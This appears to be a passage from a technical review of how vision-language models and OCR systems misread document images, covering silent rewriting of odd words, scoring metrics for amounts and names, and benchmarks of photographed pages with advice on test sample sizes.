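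Telling the model that the page may contain typos and not to correct them helps somewhat. In terms of the Smyth example, the instruction makes odd text less surprising and so weakens the prior. In a separate run with Qwen3-VL-4B, it cut the rise in WER on scrambled pages from 2.0 points to 1.1, but the error rate on clean pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%. A similar instruction reduced repairs of false sums in all ten open models that Kawakatsu and Ishiyama tested, but six still made far more repairs than expected from their ordinary confusions.

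### Do stronger priors cause more rewriting?

Lee and colleagues conclude that readers with stronger priors rewrite more. But they inferred the priors from the type of reader rather than measuring them, and two of their own systems don't fit the pattern.

Gemini-3-Flash is a general model and presumably has a strong grasp of English, yet it rewrote no scrambled words and handled altered text as well as the OCR engines did. This is probably because it extracts stronger evidence from the image. If the pixels favour "sdanartd" over "standard" by a million to one, and the prior favours "standard" by a thousand to one, "sdanartd" is still a thousand times more likely. The model's training may also have rewarded literal copying, but Google hasn't published enough to tell.

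olmOCR-2 is the opposite case. It is a document model, so by that reasoning its prior should be weaker than a general model's, yet more than half of its errors on scrambled words restored the original. LightOnOCR-2, another document model, was close behind at 54%. Training on millions of ordinary pages may actually strengthen the habit, since the expected word on such pages is nearly always the right one.

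Karamolegkou and colleagues measured dependence on the image more directly, by comparing the probability of each word with and without the page. On Greek text, olmOCR-2's fluent wrong words depended less on the image than its ordinary letter confusions did, as a strong prior would predict. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, so the same kind of error can have different causes in different models.

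*LinguDistill* (2026) comes closest to changing the language prior alone. Its method restores language ability that a small multimodal model has lost in training. The restored model turned "PEAEC" into "peace" and failed on 11 of 50 meaningless words, while the comparison model failed on 4. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with Lee's claim.

A model's size is a poor guide to how much it rewrites. In the Qwen3-VL family, WER rose by an average of 0.9 points for the 2-billion-parameter model, 1.9 for the 4-billion and 1.4 for the 30-billion. Larger models have better language priors but usually have better vision too, and the two effects may partly cancel. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Lee's, that a stronger prior causes more rewriting if the quality of the visual evidence stays the same. That quality is rarely the same in two different products.

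### Where in the model the override happens

A language model processes its input in layers, each revising the vectors from the one before. Lee and colleagues compared these vectors in Qwen3-VL-4B for the same page with the highlighted word intact and altered. The vectors were almost identical through layer 12 of 36, then diverged. By the last layer, their similarity had fallen to 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for lookalikes and 0.32 for random letters, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

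In several early and late layers, the model also gave more attention (the weight a layer gives to each part of its input) to the highlighted word when it was altered. So the model had not simply skipped the odd spelling.

The researchers then divided the scrambled words into four groups by how similar each was to the original word at the model's last layer. Of the 20 words the model rewrote, 19 were in the most similar group, where it rewrote nearly one word in five. None were in the two least similar groups. They conclude that the model rewrites a scrambled word when its internal representation stays close to that of the original.

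That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the similarity could be a result of the rewriting and not its cause. The last layer's vector directly determines the first token of the answer, so the two vectors will be similar whenever the model is about to write "standard" in both cases.

Other experiments give better evidence that the override happens in the later layers. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models counting things in altered pictures often gave the familiar number instead of the true one. In about half of these failures for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 62% for a 7-billion-parameter one, a small classifier could find the true number in a middle layer before later layers shifted towards the familiar one.

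Kawakatsu and Ishiyama stopped the part of Qwen3.5-9B that writes the result of a calculation from attending to the two numbers being multiplied, added or subtracted. On images built to tempt the model into a particular wrong digit, the rate at which it wrote that digit fell from 29.7% to 7.0%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens made almost no difference in a related measurement. The two numbers therefore help cause the wrong digit, at least in this model and the few others they tested.

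### Compression inside the model

A page also loses detail when the model compresses it into visual tokens. In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) compressed pages heavily to test whether an image could store a long text in fewer tokens than the text itself needs. Their encoder cuts a 1,024×1,024-pixel image into 4,096 patches, and a compressor reduces these to 256 visual tokens. In the smallest mode, the software shrinks the page to 512×512 pixels and the model gets only 64 tokens.

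The two smallest modes were tested on 100 English pages. The ratio in the table is the number of text tokens on the page divided by the number of visual tokens.

| Text tokens on the page | Ratio, 64 visual tokens | Accuracy | Ratio, 100 visual tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 10.5 | 96.5% | 6.7 | 98.5% |
| 800–900 | 13.2 | 83.8% | 8.5 | 96.8% |
| 1,000–1,100 | 16.5 | 79.3% | 10.6 | 91.5% |
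| 1,200–1,300 | 19.7 | 59.1% | 12.6 | 87.1% |

Accuracy stays near 97% up to a ratio of about 10 and falls to 59% near 20, though only four pages were that long. Wei and colleagues suggest that accuracy drops because longer pages have more complex layouts and their text blurs at these image sizes. An A4 page scaled to 512 pixels high has about 44 dots per inch, so a lower-case x in 10-point type is only 3 pixels high.

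Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, suspected that the language prior was doing much of the work. They rendered English text from the same benchmark as new images and made it progressively less predictable. These are the average accuracies:

| Text on the page | 64 visual tokens | 100 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Key words replaced with absurd ones | 77% | 92% | 97% |
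| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78% | 88% | 94% |
| Random strings of letters | 20% | 42% | 62% |

The errors look like those in FaithC4. DeepSeek-OCR turned "ayreadl" into "already" and the invented name "Squeaker" into "Square". PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional engine, read 94% of the original text correctly and 90% of the random text. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a far larger model, fell from 99% to 57%.

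PaddleOCR's result shows that the original pages were legible, but not that the 512-pixel copies were, because DeepSeek-OCR does the shrinking itself. Gap-filling probably explains much of the fall in the smallest mode. It is harder to explain the drop from 98% to 62% with 256 tokens that way, although random strings of mixed upper- and lowercase letters are an unusually hard test, since "s" and "S" differ only in size.

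Liang and colleagues also attribute most of the accuracy in the compressed modes to language rather than vision, but the two contributions can't be separated by subtraction, because reading a word can require both. Suppose blur leaves three possible letters at each position of a five-letter word. Of the 243 possible strings, perhaps one or two are English words, so the image and knowledge of English together identify the word, although neither could alone. If the string is random, knowledge of English doesn't narrow the options, and a guess at all five letters would be right once in 243 tries.

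An invoice number is much more like the random string. A compressed reader can therefore score well on a page of prose and still be unreliable on the reference numbers in it, because errors in those numbers barely lower the average score for the page.

### Meaningless words on signs

The same problem appears in photographs of signs and packaging. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) edited a "MOTEL" sign to read "MMOTEL" and a "PULL" sign to read "PULLa", and models still gave the original words. They also collected more than 1,700 examples with an emphasis on isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. People scored 96.8 on F1, so nearly all of the text was legible. GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 45.3, slightly below the 48.3 of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Many of the photographs also have partly hidden or low-contrast text, so the scores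 reflect difficulty seeing the text as well as the tendency to replace it with something more plausible.

Liu and colleagues found that the layers with the least attention on the area containing the text most favoured the wrong word. In FaithC4, Lee's team found that attention to a word did not predict whether the model would rewrite it. These results seem to conflict, but they can both hold because Liu's team compared layers within a model and Lee's compared words.

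They also used the finding to reduce the errors. Their method picks the layer that attends most to the text and mixes a tenth of its output into the final layer. This raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 48.3 to 53.8 without retraining, but LLaVA-NeXT, which is worse at reading text, gained only 0.6 points.

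## Scoring a reading so that wrong numbers and names count

An invoice might have 1,500 characters, eight of them in the total. If a model misreads one digit of the total and gets everything else right, its character error rate (CER) is 0.07%. The CER would be the same if its only mistake were writing "tbe" for "the" in the payment terms, even though that mistake wouldn't cause anyone to pay the wrong amount.

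### Partial credit for wrong amounts

ANLS, which gives partial credit for near matches, has a similar weakness. These are the scores for four answers when the page says "1,250.00":

| Model's answer | Edits | ANLS | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,850.00 | 1 | 0.875 | Wrong by 600 |
| 11,250.00 | 1 | 0.889 | Wrong by 10,000 |
| 1,250.08 | 1 | 0.875 | Wrong by 0.08 |
| 1250 | 4 | 0 | Right |

The worst error scores highest because its extra digit lengthens the string, so one edit is a smaller share of it. The only correct amount scores zero because dropping the comma and the decimals removes half of the characters.

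Accuracy per character is misleading for long numbers. Suppose a model reads 99.5% of characters correctly and its errors are independent. Its chance of reading an 18-digit identity number correctly is 0.995¹⁸, or about 91%, so it gets roughly one number in twelve wrong. To get 99% of the numbers right, it would need 99.94% accuracy per digit.

Real errors often cluster, since a crease or a patch of glare damages neighbouring digits together. A thousand of these numbers have 18,000 digits, of which 90 would be wrong. If those 90 errors were scattered at random, they would spoil about 86 numbers, but in clumps of three they would spoil only 30. Accuracy per character is the same in both cases, so it can't show how many numbers are entirely right, and each number has to be scored as a unit.

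*FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) measures how many facts a model preserves when it reads financial documents. Annotators marked 9,481 facts, such as amounts, dates, currency units and company names, on 859 pages. Qwen3.5-397B had a lower edit distance than Llama-4-Maverick (2.59% against 3.70%), but it preserved only 89.7% of the facts, compared with Llama's 96.9%. These scores may not cover the same pages, though. Llama's 97.65% on currency units matches 166 out of 170, but no whole number out of 170 gives Qwen's 86.14%. Neither percentage is possible for the full set of 881 currency units.

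### Wrong names

In *Au-delà du CER et du WER*, Jaud, Hamdi and colleagues (2026) measured how wrong names affect search results. They corrupted about 40,000 short documents with typical OCR confusions, ran 400 queries, and scored the results from 0 to 1 by how high the relevant documents ranked.

The score of a standard keyword search fell from 0.39 to 0.15 when every name had one wrong character, although only 16% of the words in the documents were wrong. It fell only to 0.30 when all the other words were damaged and the names were left intact. This result led to a proposal for a separate error rate for names, calculated by dividing the number of wrong words in names by the total number of words in names.

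The score for a search that tolerates misspellings fell much less, from 0.40 to 0.34. But such a search would probably miss a document in which a model had replaced one person's name with another's.

General models are prone to misreading one real word as another. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) compared the letter errors of several text-reading systems across ten languages. A general model's wrong letter produced another real word, such as "has" for "had", far more often than a random letter would. Conventional OCR engines did this at close to the random rate, and their errors looked more like "bv" for "by", which a spelling checker can catch.

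Nguyen and Zang also had a language model rate each error on a five-level scale, from cosmetic to "Reads perfectly, is false, no signal". Misreading the agency name "AGFD" as "ACFD" is far more serious on this scale than writing "strategicallv" for "strategically", though CER counts both as one edit. When people checked errors in the order of these ratings, the first tenth contained 81% to 92% of the damage they would have found by checking the worst errors first.

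CER still worked well as a summary of a whole transcription. After the usual clean-up of case and punctuation, its rank correlation with English readers' ratings was 0.93, compared with 0.89 for the severity-weighted score. CER is reasonable for comparing systems on general text, but it is a poor guide to whether the amounts and names are safe to use.

### The Uruguayan archive

The July 2026 study *When Low CER is Not Enough* shows why wrong names and numbers matter in an archive. The Berrutti Archive holds more than 3 million microfilmed pages, mostly from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973–1985. Human rights investigators use such records to identify victims. The researchers tested 17 systems on 175 typewritten pages cleared for release. For privacy reasons, they used only systems that run locally, so the results don't cover Claude, GPT or Gemini.

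They compared four OCR engines, ten document models and three general models, one of which they ran with and without a reasoning mode. The table shows a selection.

| System | Type | Mean CER | Median CER | Mean WER | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning | General | 11.2% | 1.7% | 15.1% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 | General | 9.2% | 2.0% | 18.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemma 4 | General | 10.1% | 3.3% | 24.3% | 9.4% |
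| Surya | Document | 8.9% | 4.0% | 19.1% | 11.4% |
| Qianfan-OCR | Document | 23.8% | 4.5% | 37.7% | 12.8% |
| docTR | OCR engine | 10.2% | 5.7% | 31.4% | 25.2% |
| Tesseract | OCR engine | 20.9% | 11.9% | 41.2% | 29.6% |

The large gaps between mean and median come from a few pages that the models read very badly. They skipped whole blocks of text or got stuck repeating the same text, often after a row of dots. Reasoning improved Qwen's median CER but worsened its mean. docTR's mean CER was lower than that of 9 of the 14 multimodal entries, although the abstract says the multimodal models "consistently" had lower error rates.

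A missing block or an endless loop is easy to notice. The researchers were more worried about hallucinations, which they define as plausible text that the image contradicts or gives no evidence for. Supplying a suitable word that isn't on the page counts as a hallucination, but reading a faded "e" as a "c" doesn't.

In tests, models added names to lists of people, even where the print was clear. They also replaced names of people and countries with other names, mostly in legible passages. The prompt included instructions not to invent text and to write "[ilegible]" where the models couldn't read it. Most of the models shown still wrote words for one unreadable patch, and the words differed between models.

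An invented 15-character name adds only 0.75 percentage points to the CER of a 2,000-character page. Fifteen garbled characters add the same amount, but a historian would notice those and go back to the film, whereas the invented name could place someone in a police file in which they never appeared. A model with a lower CER can therefore be more dangerous to rely on. docTR misread many words, but it seemed to copy the typists' spelling mistakes instead of correcting them.

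The study doesn't establish that docTR is safer overall, because its examples show that accurate models hallucinate but not how often. *METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026), which tests 16 readers on historical and modern documents, reports a hallucination count beside the CER, but for only five documents per model. The counts range from zero to two, which is too low to rank the models.

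### Checking the type and place of an answer

*Where is this coming from?* (Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a replacement for ANLS. It scores how well an answer matches the correct one, using a rule that depends on the answer's type. Text gets partial credit, a number must be exactly right, and in a mixed answer such as "12 milligrams" the number has ten times the weight of the words. It also scores whether the answer appears in the document and how close it is to the correct answer.

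If d is the distance between the two places, as a fraction of the page from 0 to 1, the place score is g = e^(−d/(1−d)). It is 1 when the places coincide and 0 when the answer is nowhere on the page. With m as the match score, the total is

s = α × m + (1 − α) × g

They set α to 0.25, so place counts for three times as much as the match.

The paper's opening example of what is wrong with ANLS contains an error. The paper says that "26" would score 0.5 against the correct answer "12" because the two share a digit. But the shared 2 is in a different position, so turning "12" into "26" takes two edits, which for two characters gives a similarity of 0. Even "22", which needs only one edit, would score 0 under the usual cut-off.

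Another of the paper's examples is sound. Asked which age group uses social media most, one model answered "18-24 year olds" when the correct answer was "18-29 year olds". The wrong answer differs by one character in 15, so ANLS gives it 0.93, while the correct but shorter "18-29 group" gets 0.53. The new score gives the wrong answer 0 and the correct one 0.98. Three annotators judged pairs of answers that the two scores ranked in opposite order, and they mostly agreed with the new score.

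The place score helps catch invented answers but is much less useful against misread digits. When an answer isn't on the page word for word, the method finds the most similar string. For "1,850.00", that would probably be the true amount, "1,250.00", so the wrong answer would get full marks for place and a total of 0.75. In the paper's table, "up to 1z milligrams" also gets 0.75. Setting α to 1 fixes this by ignoring place altogether, which suggests reporting the two scores separately.

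### A procedure for scoring fields

The first step is to choose the fields where an error would do harm and have people transcribe them. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (2026) used reference transcriptions produced by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite because most pages had no human transcription. With such a reference, any misreading that a tested model shares with Gemini counts as correct.

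Each critical field must then match exactly, under rules fixed before anyone sees the results. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends comparing amounts as decimal numbers, so that "1250" equals "1,250.00", and identifiers character by character. Dates in different formats may match only if the order of day and month is known, since 03/04/2026 could be in March or April. The unit, period, company and sign must also be right. Accountants write negative amounts in brackets, so "(1,200)" does not match "1,200".

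Names should be scored as strictly as numbers. *Problem Solved?*, a 2025 paper on extracting information from documents, gives an example in which fuzzy matching accepts "Jim Slatters" for "Jim Slattery". That may be acceptable when testing whether a model found the right field, but not when the name goes into a payment or a record.

Amounts, dates and names should have separate tallies, because an average can hide a weak result for one of them. On 750 test documents in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), GPT-4.1 averaged 0.90, with 1.00 for the bank, 0.96 for the amount, 0.86 for the payee and 0.79 for the date. The tally should also separate wrong values from extra ones, because GPT-4.1 found nearly all the correct dates but returned many others with them.

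It also helps to report how many documents the model reads without any errors, as *ExtractBench Pro* (2026) does. If a model gets 98% of fields right and errors are independent, only 82% of invoices with ten fields will need no correction.

In full transcriptions, invented text should be counted separately from other errors. A checker can try to match each wrong passage to a place on the page. "Petcrscn" matches a badly printed "Petersen", so it is garbled, while an extra name in a list matches nothing, so it is invented. Names replaced with other names need a separate category, because they have a place on the page but look like correct readings.

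Runaway output should also stay out of the average. In METATR, LightOnOCR-2 had a CER of 1,693% on ten paragraphs from old Spanish marriage records. That figure is almost useless for judging how the model reads an ordinary line. The Arabic, English and French comparison caps each page's CER at 100% before averaging and reports the share of failed pages separately.

Flagged errors do much less harm than silent ones, so they need a separate count. A useful rule from *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) is that a reply that mentions a limitation and then gives an answer anyway is not an abstention. By that rule, "The image is blurry, but the total is €1,430.00" is a wrong answer if the total is misread. The score should also count unnecessary flags, because a model could avoid every silent error by flagging every field.

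The last step is to set a penalty for each kind of error. *KIEval* (2025) counts the corrections a person would have to make, whether changing a value, adding a missing one or deleting an extra one. That works for errors someone notices, but a silent error in an amount may not be found until after the payment, so it needs a much higher penalty.

Suppose two systems each read an amount, a date and a supplier name from 1,000 invoices. A clerk needs one minute to fill in a field that the system left blank and flagged. Correcting an error that the system did not flag takes 10 minutes for a date or name and 60 for an amount. The counts and times are invented.

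| | Minutes each | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent errors in amounts | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| Silent errors in dates and names | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| Fields left blank and flagged | 1 | 10 | 90 |
| Fields correct, of 3,000 | | 98.3% | 96.0% |
| **Total cost in minutes** | | **1,410** | **640** |

System A has fewer than half as many failures as System B, but using it takes more than twice as much time. The ranking doesn't depend on the exact figure of 60 minutes, since B takes less time whenever a silent error in an amount adds more than about 9 minutes.

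Comparing systems this way requires enough test documents. On 100 invoices, the same two systems would make an average of 2 and 0.5 silent errors in amounts, so chance could easily reverse their order.

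## Testing models on photographs of real documents

Benchmark builders usually print pages from an existing test and photograph the prints, so they already have the correct answers and a clean copy of each page for comparison. A folder of old phone pictures makes a poor test because it has neither. If a model answers a question correctly from the original page but wrongly from the photograph, the photograph probably caused the error.

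### Building WildDoc

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) built *WildDoc* from pages in three established tests: DocVQA (questions about scanned documents), ChartQA (charts) and TableVQA (tables). They printed the pages on high-resolution printers and photographed each one four times under different conditions, producing over 12,000 images. The photographers used many kinds of camera and followed set combinations of location, lighting, camera angle, paper damage such as creases, and effects such as shadow or blur. Photography cost about $5,000 and checking about $500, together roughly 46 cents an image.

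Inspectors checked that each photograph was taken as instructed and showed the whole page. They then checked that a person could still find the answers to the questions in it. If not, the photographers took it again.

Wang and colleagues also measured legibility directly by asking people 1,000 DocVQA questions. People answered 97.2% correctly from the photographs and 98.1% from the original scans, a difference that could be due to chance. The photographs were still clearly worse images, with an automatic quality score of 1.57 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.40 for the scans.

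The human test didn't cover charts or tables. People could presumably view each photograph at full size, whereas some models receive a reduced copy. Because the photographers retook unreadable pictures, WildDoc doesn't test whether a model invents an answer when the text is illegible.

### Right on all four photographs

An average over all the photographs doesn't show how much a model's answer depends on the particular picture. WildDoc therefore has a second measure, the consistency score:

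consistency = (questions answered correctly on all four photographs) / (all questions)

These are 2025 results, averaged over the three sources, for models that are now old:

| Model | Original pages | Photographs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 89.5 | 73.7 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 89.4 | 70.6 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.8 | 67.3 | 45.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.6 | 59.6 | 45.2 |
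| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 49.3 | 29.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.4 | 45.5 | 25.5 |

GPT-4o lost 35.3 points on average. Doubao-1.5-pro had the highest consistency score, 55.0. It was made by ByteDance, where most of the WildDoc team worked. The paper's introduction gives the score as 50.6, but 55.0 agrees with the separate results in its main table.

Scores on clean pages predicted scores on photographs poorly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and InternVL2.5-78B both scored 95.4 on the original DocVQA pages, but on the photographs Claude scored 54.3 and InternVL scored 69.5.

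GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each lost more than 50 points on charts. Part of this may be due to scoring. ChartQA's usual rule accepts a number within 5% of the correct one, whereas WildDoc defines accuracy as an exact match. If the scores for the original charts used the looser rule, the comparison exaggerates the loss.

The consistency score also shows whether errors depend more on the question or on the photograph. Doubao's average accuracy on chart questions was 79.5% across the photographs. It would answer a question correctly on all four photographs about 40% of the time (0.795⁴) if its errors were spread at random, and 79.5% of the time if the photograph made no difference. The actual figure was 66.6%, so some questions were much harder than others, but the photograph also mattered.

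On the remaining third of the questions, Doubao was still right on about 39% of the photographs. A second photograph would therefore sometimes produce the correct answer, but the user might not know which of the two answers to trust.

### Whole pages in 17 languages

A question tests only the part of the page that contains the answer. Most later benchmarks instead test parsing, which means converting a whole page into text with its tables, formulas and reading order intact.

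For *MDPBench*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 850 pages in 17 languages and photographed each one twice indoors and once outdoors. They bent or crumpled some prints and photographed other pages on a screen. Including the originals, the benchmark has 3,400 images, of which 680 are private so that developers can't train on them. The 23 systems tested scored an average of 17.8 points lower on the photographs than on the originals.

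| Model | Original pages | Photographs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.4 | 85.1 | 5.3 |
| dots.mocr | 90.5 | 77.2 | 13.3 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 87.4 | 75.2 | 12.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0 | 69.3 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.6 | 63.0 | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 80.7 | 42.2 | 38.5 |

On average, the systems scored 14.0 points lower on non-Latin scripts than on Latin ones. GLM-OCR, a document model, scored 84.5 in English and 21.7 in Arabic, so an average across languages would be of little use to someone reading Arabic invoices.

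Some of the errors are hard to see. In Russian text, models replaced Cyrillic letters with Latin ones of identical shape, so the word looks correct but a search for it will fail. In Hindi, they often dropped vowel marks, which can change a name.

The reference text may slightly favour the models that helped to produce it. Dots.ocr, PaddleOCR-VL, Qwen3-VL and, for difficult passages, Gemini 3 Pro drafted the transcriptions. Annotators then corrected them, and a separate reviewer checked each page.

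*DocPTBench* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests translation as well as parsing. It starts with 981 pages from OmniDocBench, a widely used parsing test, and reports results on 1,381 "photographed" images. Only 400 of these are real photographs, showing 100 pages under four conditions each, and the other 981 are simulations. The main results combine the two, so the average parsing losses, about 18 points for general models and 25 for document models, mostly reflect simulated damage.

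Du and colleagues scored translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Scores were 12% lower on average for photographs than for clean page images. But scores had already dropped sharply between text input and clean images. Qwen-VL-Max scored 69.4 when translating English text into Chinese, and 41.0 when it had to read the same text from a clean image. Asking it to transcribe the page before translating raised its score on clean images to 47.6.

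### Curved pages and displaced table cells

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training*, rephotographed the whole of OmniDocBench, which has 1,355 pages in the version they used. They folded, bent and crumpled prints, and photographed other pages on monitors and phones. They call the result Wild-OmniDocBench. Its overall score is the average of three parts:

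overall = (text accuracy + formula score + table score) / 3

Each part runs from 0 to 100, and text accuracy is 100 minus the edit distance as a percentage.

Text and table scores can fall by very different amounts. For Qwen3-VL-235B, text accuracy fell only from 93.1 to 90.1 on the photographs, but the table score fell from 86.2 to 68.3. In one example from WildDoc, Qwen2.5-VL-72B matched up table cells from different rows. On a photographed invoice, a model making this mistake could return the price from the line above with every digit correct.

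Models that divide a page into regions before reading it lost the most points. PaddleOCR-VL fell from 91.9 to 72.2 overall, and MinerU2.5 from 90.7 to 70.9. Models that read the page in one pass lost 7 to 13 points. The researchers blame the layout stage for the larger drops, because a rectangular box doesn't fit a curved paragraph well.

Training data also seems to matter a lot. The team trained one version of its own one-pass model, DocHumming, on varied synthetic pages, about a fifth of which imitated photographs, and that version lost 6.7 points. A version trained on the same amount of conventional data lost 11.1 points.

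Newer models that read in stages have caught up. *TeleOCR* (Cai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.5 for its own staged model, which outlines regions with flexible shapes, and 87.4 for PaddleOCR-VL-1.6. The best one-pass model in its comparison, OvisOCR2, scored 87.9.

Differences of a few points between papers mean little. Dots.ocr scored 78.0 in the original Wild-OmniDocBench results, but both Cai and colleagues and the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) give it 81.8.

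### Tracing errors to capture conditions

If a model fails on a creased receipt in poor light, the cause could be the crease, the light, or the dense layout of receipts. In *CC-OCR v2*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such causes by labelling each of 7,093 samples with ten factors, including capture method, sharpness, lighting, obstructions such as stamps, and the form of the text. They tested 17 models on five kinds of task, and Qwen3.7-Plus had the highest average score, 76.6.

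Most models had more trouble with blurred and low-resolution images than with clear ones. Whether the image was a photograph, a scan or a screenshot mattered less. Individual models also had their own weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, did notably worse on smeared text and text under stamps.

The type of document made a large difference too. Kimi K2.5 scored 86.6 on books but 44.3 on receipts, while Qwen3.7-Plus scored 86.4 on books and 72.4 on receipts. A company that processes receipts would care much more about the receipt scores than about either model's average.

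The causes of these failures are less certain than the failures themselves. Peng and colleagues say they estimated each factor's effect while controlling for the others, but their published charts show simple averages. If blurred images in the collection are more often receipts, errors caused by the layout could look like effects of blur. About 91.5% of the images are clear, which leaves roughly 600 with any kind of poor quality. A category could appear in the charts with as few as five samples.

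*Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026) is better suited to finding causes. It includes five captures of every OmniDocBench page, one each for scanning, warping, screen photography, illumination and skew. All five sets contain the same pages, so differences between them can't come from the type of document.

### Real capture compared with simulated damage

Simulated damage is much cheaper than photography, but it may not give the same results. PureDocBench, described in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026), allows a comparison because it has both kinds of image for the same pages. Its developers had language models write 1,475 pages of invoices, medical records, contracts and other documents as web code. They took the correct text from the code and had people check it.

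Each page comes in three versions. The first is a clean image. In the second, software imitates damage such as ageing, photocopying, compression and uneven lighting. The third is an image degraded in real use, either a phone photograph of a print, photocopy or screen, or a screenshot that a social media service has compressed.

Across 58 models, the average score fell by 3.3 points with simulated damage and by 11.6 with real capture. The table shows a selection.

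| Model | Clean | Simulated damage | Real capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 87.2 | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 83.0 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 80.0 | 79.1 | 75.7 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 75.9 | 71.8 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.4 | 72.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0 | 69.3 | 72.0 |

TeleOCR scored highest on clean pages, GLM-5.3-Flash on simulated damage, and Gemini 3.6 Flash on real captures. The simulation also poorly predicted how much individual models would lose on real images. Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini 3.6 Flash each lost less than a point on the simulated images, but lost 9.7 and 4.2 points, respectively, on the real ones.

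Simulation may still work with harsher settings, since stronger blur or sharper bends would have produced larger losses. Some of the real images were also too poor to be a fair test, since reviewers found 83 very difficult to read. If every page counts equally, these would explain at most about 4 of the 11.6 points, even if all models scored zero on them. According to the paper, excluding them leaves the rankings largely unchanged.

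These averages don't measure how much harm an error could do. GLM-OCR changed the total on a clean shipping document from USD 426,370.00 to USD 420,370.00, but copied the amount in words correctly. In an unevenly lit image, Gemini 3.1 Pro turned a clearly readable "+11%" into "112%". MinerU2.5-Pro left "Hazelnut" out of a dish on a photographed menu, which could harm someone with an allergy. None of these errors would noticeably change a page's parsing score, so a company's own test should score the important fields separately.

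### Building a small test from one's own documents

A company can use public benchmarks to narrow down its choice of models, but it needs to test each model on a sample of its own documents to estimate how often the model will misread the totals on its invoices.

The test documents should be a random sample from several weeks of normal work, not the ones staff remember as difficult. CC-OCR v2 deliberately includes many cases on which models fail, so it is useful for finding weaknesses but not for estimating everyday error rates.

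Including extra examples of a rare problem can still make sense if the final calculation weights each kind of photograph by how common it is in practice. Suppose a model misreads 1% of totals in clear photographs and 8% in blurred ones. If half of the test images are blurred, the test gives an error rate of 4.5%. But if only a tenth of the company's photographs are blurred, the real rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8%, or 1.7%.

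If the real documents are confidential, the company can make invoices with invented names and amounts, as PureDocBench did for its pages, and print them. No model can have seen these invoices in training.

The people who normally photograph the documents should take the test photographs, using their own phones in their usual surroundings. They should record the phone, lighting and angle, and keep a flatbed scan of each page for comparison. MDPBench's plan of two photographs indoors and one outdoors is easy to copy. To measure the effect of one condition, such as glare, they should photograph the same page with and without it and change nothing else.

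To check legibility, two people who haven't seen the originals should read the important fields from each photograph, first at the size the model receives and then at full size. They should mark any character they are unsure of rather than infer it from other numbers on the page.

| What people can read | Meaning for the test |
|---|---|
| The field in both versions | A wrong answer is the model's error |
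| The field only at full size | Shrinking the image removed the detail |
| The field in neither version | The correct output is a gap |

WildDoc's photographers retook unreadable pictures, but a company should keep some of its own unreadable pictures in the test and score them separately. These pictures show whether the model leaves a value blank or invents one when it can't read the text.

**Sample size for one model.** If a model misreads a share p of fields and its errors are independent, its chance of making no errors in n fields is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, this must be no more than 5%, which requires about 3/p fields:

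| True error rate | Fields needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The table also works in reverse. If a model reads 299 totals without an error, its error rate is probably below 1%, but it could still be above 0.1%. Measuring the rate takes more data than detecting an error. Eight errors in 400 fields, for example, give an estimate of 2%, plus or minus about 1.4 points.

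**Sample size for comparing two models.** For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each model has to read about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

fields. One model that misreads 2% of invoice totals and another that misreads 0.5% would each need to read about 860 invoices. Both should read the same photographs, because they will often fail on the same ones. If the weaker model also makes four in five of the better model's errors, about 590 invoices are enough.

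**Repeated photographs.** Four photographs of one invoice provide less information than single photographs of four invoices, because a field that is hard to read in one picture is often hard to read in the others. If r is the correlation between errors on photographs of the same page, m photographs of each page are worth

m / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

separate pages. Doubao's chart results in WildDoc fit a correlation of about 0.6, under a standard statistical model in which some questions are harder than others. Four photographs are then worth only about 1.4 pages, so 400 photographs of 100 invoices give about as much information as single photographs of 143 invoices. A company on a small budget should therefore photograph most of its documents once, and repeat perhaps 50 of them to measure consistency.

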